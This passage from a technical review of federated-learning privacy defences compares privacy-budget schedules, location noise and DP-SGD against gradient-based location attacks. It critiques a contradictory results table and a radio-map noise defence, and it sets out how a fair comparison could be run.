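Researchers disagree about which rounds should get the most privacy budget. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) includes an option that favours early rounds, because gradients tend to be larger then. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) instead increases the budget by a fixed factor after each round, within set limits. With a factor of 1/0.9, for example, round 20 gets 7.4 times as much as round 1.

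The results for ST-GIA support saving privacy budget for later rounds, because the attack succeeded most often in the early ones. For DP-SGD, accuracy is another reason to do so, since a given amount of noise distorts large gradients less than small ones.

Every schedule has to divide a limited privacy budget among the training rounds. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) compared runs of 25, 50 and 100 rounds and found that accuracy improved more slowly as rounds were added, because each round received less budget.

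Location noise has a simpler option if the phone trains on the same places repeatedly. Suppose the phone trains on its owner's home in ten rounds and draws new noise each time, with a total budget of 50 per kilometre. An attacker can combine the ten reports, giving more weight to the accurate ones. The attacker's error is about 310 metres if the phone spends the budget evenly, but about 190 metres with γ = 0.9, because the first few reports are more accurate.

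The phone could instead draw the noise once, with a budget of 25 per kilometre, half that of the γ = 0.9 schedule, and reuse the noised point in every round. This would protect against averaging as well as the schedule does, again leaving the attacker with an error of about 190 metres. The training data would be off by 160 metres on average in every round, instead of 200 metres in the first and several kilometres in the later ones.

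### Whether the choice of γ leaks data

Measuring AD requires knowing the true location. If the phones measure it on their own data, the amount of noise depends on the locations the noise is supposed to hide.

Suppose two houses are 50 metres apart. A phone at the house where attacks succeed more easily uses ε = 5 per kilometre, and a phone at the other uses ε = 20. A noised point that lands a kilometre away from both is then about 110 times as likely to come from the first house, though even the weaker guarantee (ε = 20) should have limited this factor to 2.7. Galli and colleagues' method for grouping clients has the same flaw, because it scales the noise to the length of each client's private update.

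*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses one clipping length for all clients, because adapting it to each client would have exposed the size of that client's gradients to the server.

In Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, all users share the same ε_*t* in a given round. This makes the leak smaller but doesn't remove it, because an average over 100 users' attack results still depends on each user's data. The safest solution is to run the attacks on public or simulated trajectories and fix the whole ε_*t* schedule before training starts.

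The server could also adjust the budget during training using only what it has already received. *LAPA-based Dynamic Privacy Optimization for Wireless Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) partly does this by tracking how the global gradient changes from round to round. But it also sets each device's budget by how far that device's gradient deviates from the global one, so the budget again depends on private data.

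Choosing budgets along the way complicates the privacy accounting, because the usual composition theorems assume budgets fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the privacy filter, which stops the process before the total privacy loss exceeds a set limit. Simply adding the ε values still gives a valid bound, no looser than for fixed budgets, as *DDUO* (2021) explains. This covers the rule of Zheng and colleagues, which never uses more than the remaining budget. For the tighter accounting that DP-SGD needs, *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) describes filters that essentially match the standard bounds for fixed budgets. All of these results require each budget to depend only on earlier outputs, so none of them applies when γ is measured on the raw data.

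### A table that contradicts its text

The follow-up paper reports the average reconstruction error under each defence, presumably in metres. A larger error means better protection.

| Defence | Bus data, ε = 1 | Bus data, ε = 10 | Bus data, ε = 50 | Gowalla, ε = 1 | Gowalla, ε = 10 | Gowalla, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 4,960 | 1,523 | 251 | 6,944 | 1,848 | 378 |
| Geo-indistinguishability | 3,421 | 1,362 | 154 | 4,820 | 1,671 | 257 |
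| Geo-indistinguishability along roads | 2,653 | 1,124 | 78 | 3,711 | 1,416 | 129 |
| Adaptive scheme | 1,586 | 953 | 65 | 2,304 | 1,165 | 94 |

According to the accompanying text, the adaptive scheme has a higher error than the other defences in most cases at the same ε, but in the table it has the lowest error in every case. It also has the lowest error at ε = 5 and ε = 20, and for a third dataset from Tokyo.

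The numbers are more likely to be right than the sentence, because they put the other three defences in the same order as the first paper did, with DP-SGD protecting best. One would also expect a low error from PGEM, which can't move a location outside the user's domain. If the rows were in reverse order, DP-SGD would have the lowest error, which would contradict the first paper.

The scheme may still offer a better trade-off between accuracy and protection. The team's accuracy plots compare the defences at equal attack success, and a method that adds less noise at a given ε can compensate by running at a lower ε. But the table doesn't support the claim that the scheme protects better at the same ε.

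At ε = 50 it may offer almost no protection. Its error of 65 on the bus data is close to the attacks' error without any defence in round 10 and far below their errors of 200 or more in round 20, so the figure probably comes from an early round.

### Radio maps and misleading noise

Tian, Chen and colleagues (December 2025), in *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction*, also added noise to gradients but designed it specifically for location data. They trained a model of signal strength between users on the ground and base stations in the air. The model divides a simulated 300 by 300 metre city district into 3 by 3 metre cells and learns the height of a virtual obstacle in each. An obstacle weakens the signal if it is tall enough to block the straight line between the user and the base station.

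The gradient of such a model has an entry for each cell of the map, which can differ from zero only if one of the user's signal paths crosses that cell. All the paths start at the user, so they become sparser with distance. Tian and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient never increases with distance along any line from the user, provided that the model consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates the heights along that line.

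To find the user, an attacker can simply average the coordinates *c*ₘ of all the cells, weighted by the size of their gradient entries *G*ₘ:

estimate = Σ |*G*ₘ|^ν · *c*ₘ / Σ |*G*ₘ|^ν

A larger ν gives more weight to the largest entries. In the first pass of training, the attack located users to within 7 to 9 metres, depending on ν. After 200 passes, the error was still only 27 to 31 metres. Unlike ST-GIA, the attack needs no search or dummy data.

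The defence clips the gradient and adds Gaussian noise, with a different amount in each cell. Together, the squared gradient and the noise form a smooth slope across the map, which hides the peak around the user and shifts the weighted average to one side. The total noise is at most μ times the squared length of the gradient. For a fine grid, the attacker's error approaches

‖Δ_g + μΔ_n‖ / (1 + μ)

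Here Δ_g is the attack's error without noise, and Δ_n is the offset between the user and the centre of the noise. The error with noise is largest when both point in the same direction. If the attack is 10 metres off without noise and the centre of the noise lies 150 metres from the user in the same direction, the error is 80 metres at μ = 1 and 137 metres at μ = 10.

In the simulations, this raised the attacker's error from about 30 metres to over 180. The study's headline figure is a 0.2-decibel increase in the map's error relative to training with evenly spread noise. Compared with no noise, the error rose by 0.44 decibels at μ = 50, from 3.81 to 4.25, which is still a small increase. In the campus study by Bakopoulou and colleagues, local differential privacy at ε = 10 raised the error from around 5 decibels to about 25.

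However, Tian and colleagues measured accuracy and privacy at different values of ρ, a parameter that controls how evenly the defence spreads the noise. They measured accuracy at ρ = 50, but they tested the effect of μ on the attack at ρ = 1, where the noise is more concentrated and misleads the attacker most. At ρ = 1 the attacker's error exceeded 220 metres with large amounts of noise, and at ρ = 100 it was around 150 metres.

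The defence also cannot guarantee an error of 180 metres in an area this small. If users are spread evenly over the district, someone who ignores the gradients and always guesses the centre has a typical error of 122 metres. The noise therefore makes the gradient-based attack less accurate than guessing the centre, and anyone who knows about the defence would stop using that attack.

Such an attacker might do much better than guess the centre. Cells where the squared gradient already rises above the slope get no noise, and those cells are usually around the user. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cells hold nearly all of the gradient's energy. At μ = 50, those cells together would still have about twice the energy of a typical block of 100 cells elsewhere, so an attacker could look for a block with unusually high energy.

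Tian and colleagues call the method differential privacy but give no ε. The noise depends on the user's private gradient and true location, so the standard proof for Gaussian noise doesn't apply.

### What a fair comparison would need

These experiments are hard to compare, even using their reported ε values. The papers on ST-GIA don't state the unit of distance for geo-indistinguishability, and the unit alone can determine how the methods rank. At ε = 1 per kilometre, 9% of noised points lie within 500 metres of the true location, compared with 96% at ε = 1 per 100 metres. For DP-SGD, the clipping norm and δ are also missing.

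A fair test would use the same data, model and number of rounds for every defence, and the same server that sees each phone's update. Researchers would run each defence at many noise levels and compare accuracy at equal attack success, as Zheng and colleagues did in their plots. They would also test an attacker who has the road map but no gradients, to show how much the gradients add. They would report results for homes and other sensitive places separately, because an average over bus stops can hide the cases that matter most.

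The comparison would also have to test each defence against an attacker who knows how it works. An attacker on DP-SGD would compare the noised gradient with the gradients of candidate places, which can succeed when an open-ended search fails. An attacker on location noise would average repeated reports and fit a plausible path through them. An attacker on PGEM should know the user's domain.

A simple calculation can put the two kinds of noise on a common scale before any experiment. Suppose the attacker has to choose between two equally likely places 200 metres apart. With planar Laplace noise at 6.9 per kilometre, picking the place closer to the report is right about 70% of the time. (The 80% given earlier for this setting is the limit for the most revealing reports.) With DP-SGD, the attacker computes the gradient for each place and picks the closer match. If the two clipped gradients are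 a distance Δ apart, the success rate after *T* rounds with fresh noise is

Φ(Δ·√*T* / (2σ*C*))

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. For Δ = *C*, a noise multiplier of 0.98 also gives 70% in one round. With both methods set to this level, other questions have quite different answers:

| The attacker's choice | Location noise, drawn once | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m apart, one round | 70% | 70% |
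| 200 m apart, ten rounds | 70% | 95% |
| 10 km apart, one round | almost 100% | at most 85% |
| 10 km apart, ten rounds | almost 100% | at most 99.9% |

Location noise protects better than DP-SGD when a phone takes part in many rounds and the goal is only to hide which of several nearby places its owner visited. DP-SGD can hide which part of the city someone was in, but only for a few rounds at this noise level.

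The 200-metre figures for DP-SGD depend heavily on the model. If the model has separate parameters for each place, the gradients of neighbouring places can be more than *C* apart, in which case the attacker does better than in the table. If the model takes coordinates as input, as in the earlier example where moving 200 metres turned the gradient by 0.6 degrees, Δ is about 0.01*C*. The attacker would then be right barely more than half the time, even after ten rounds.
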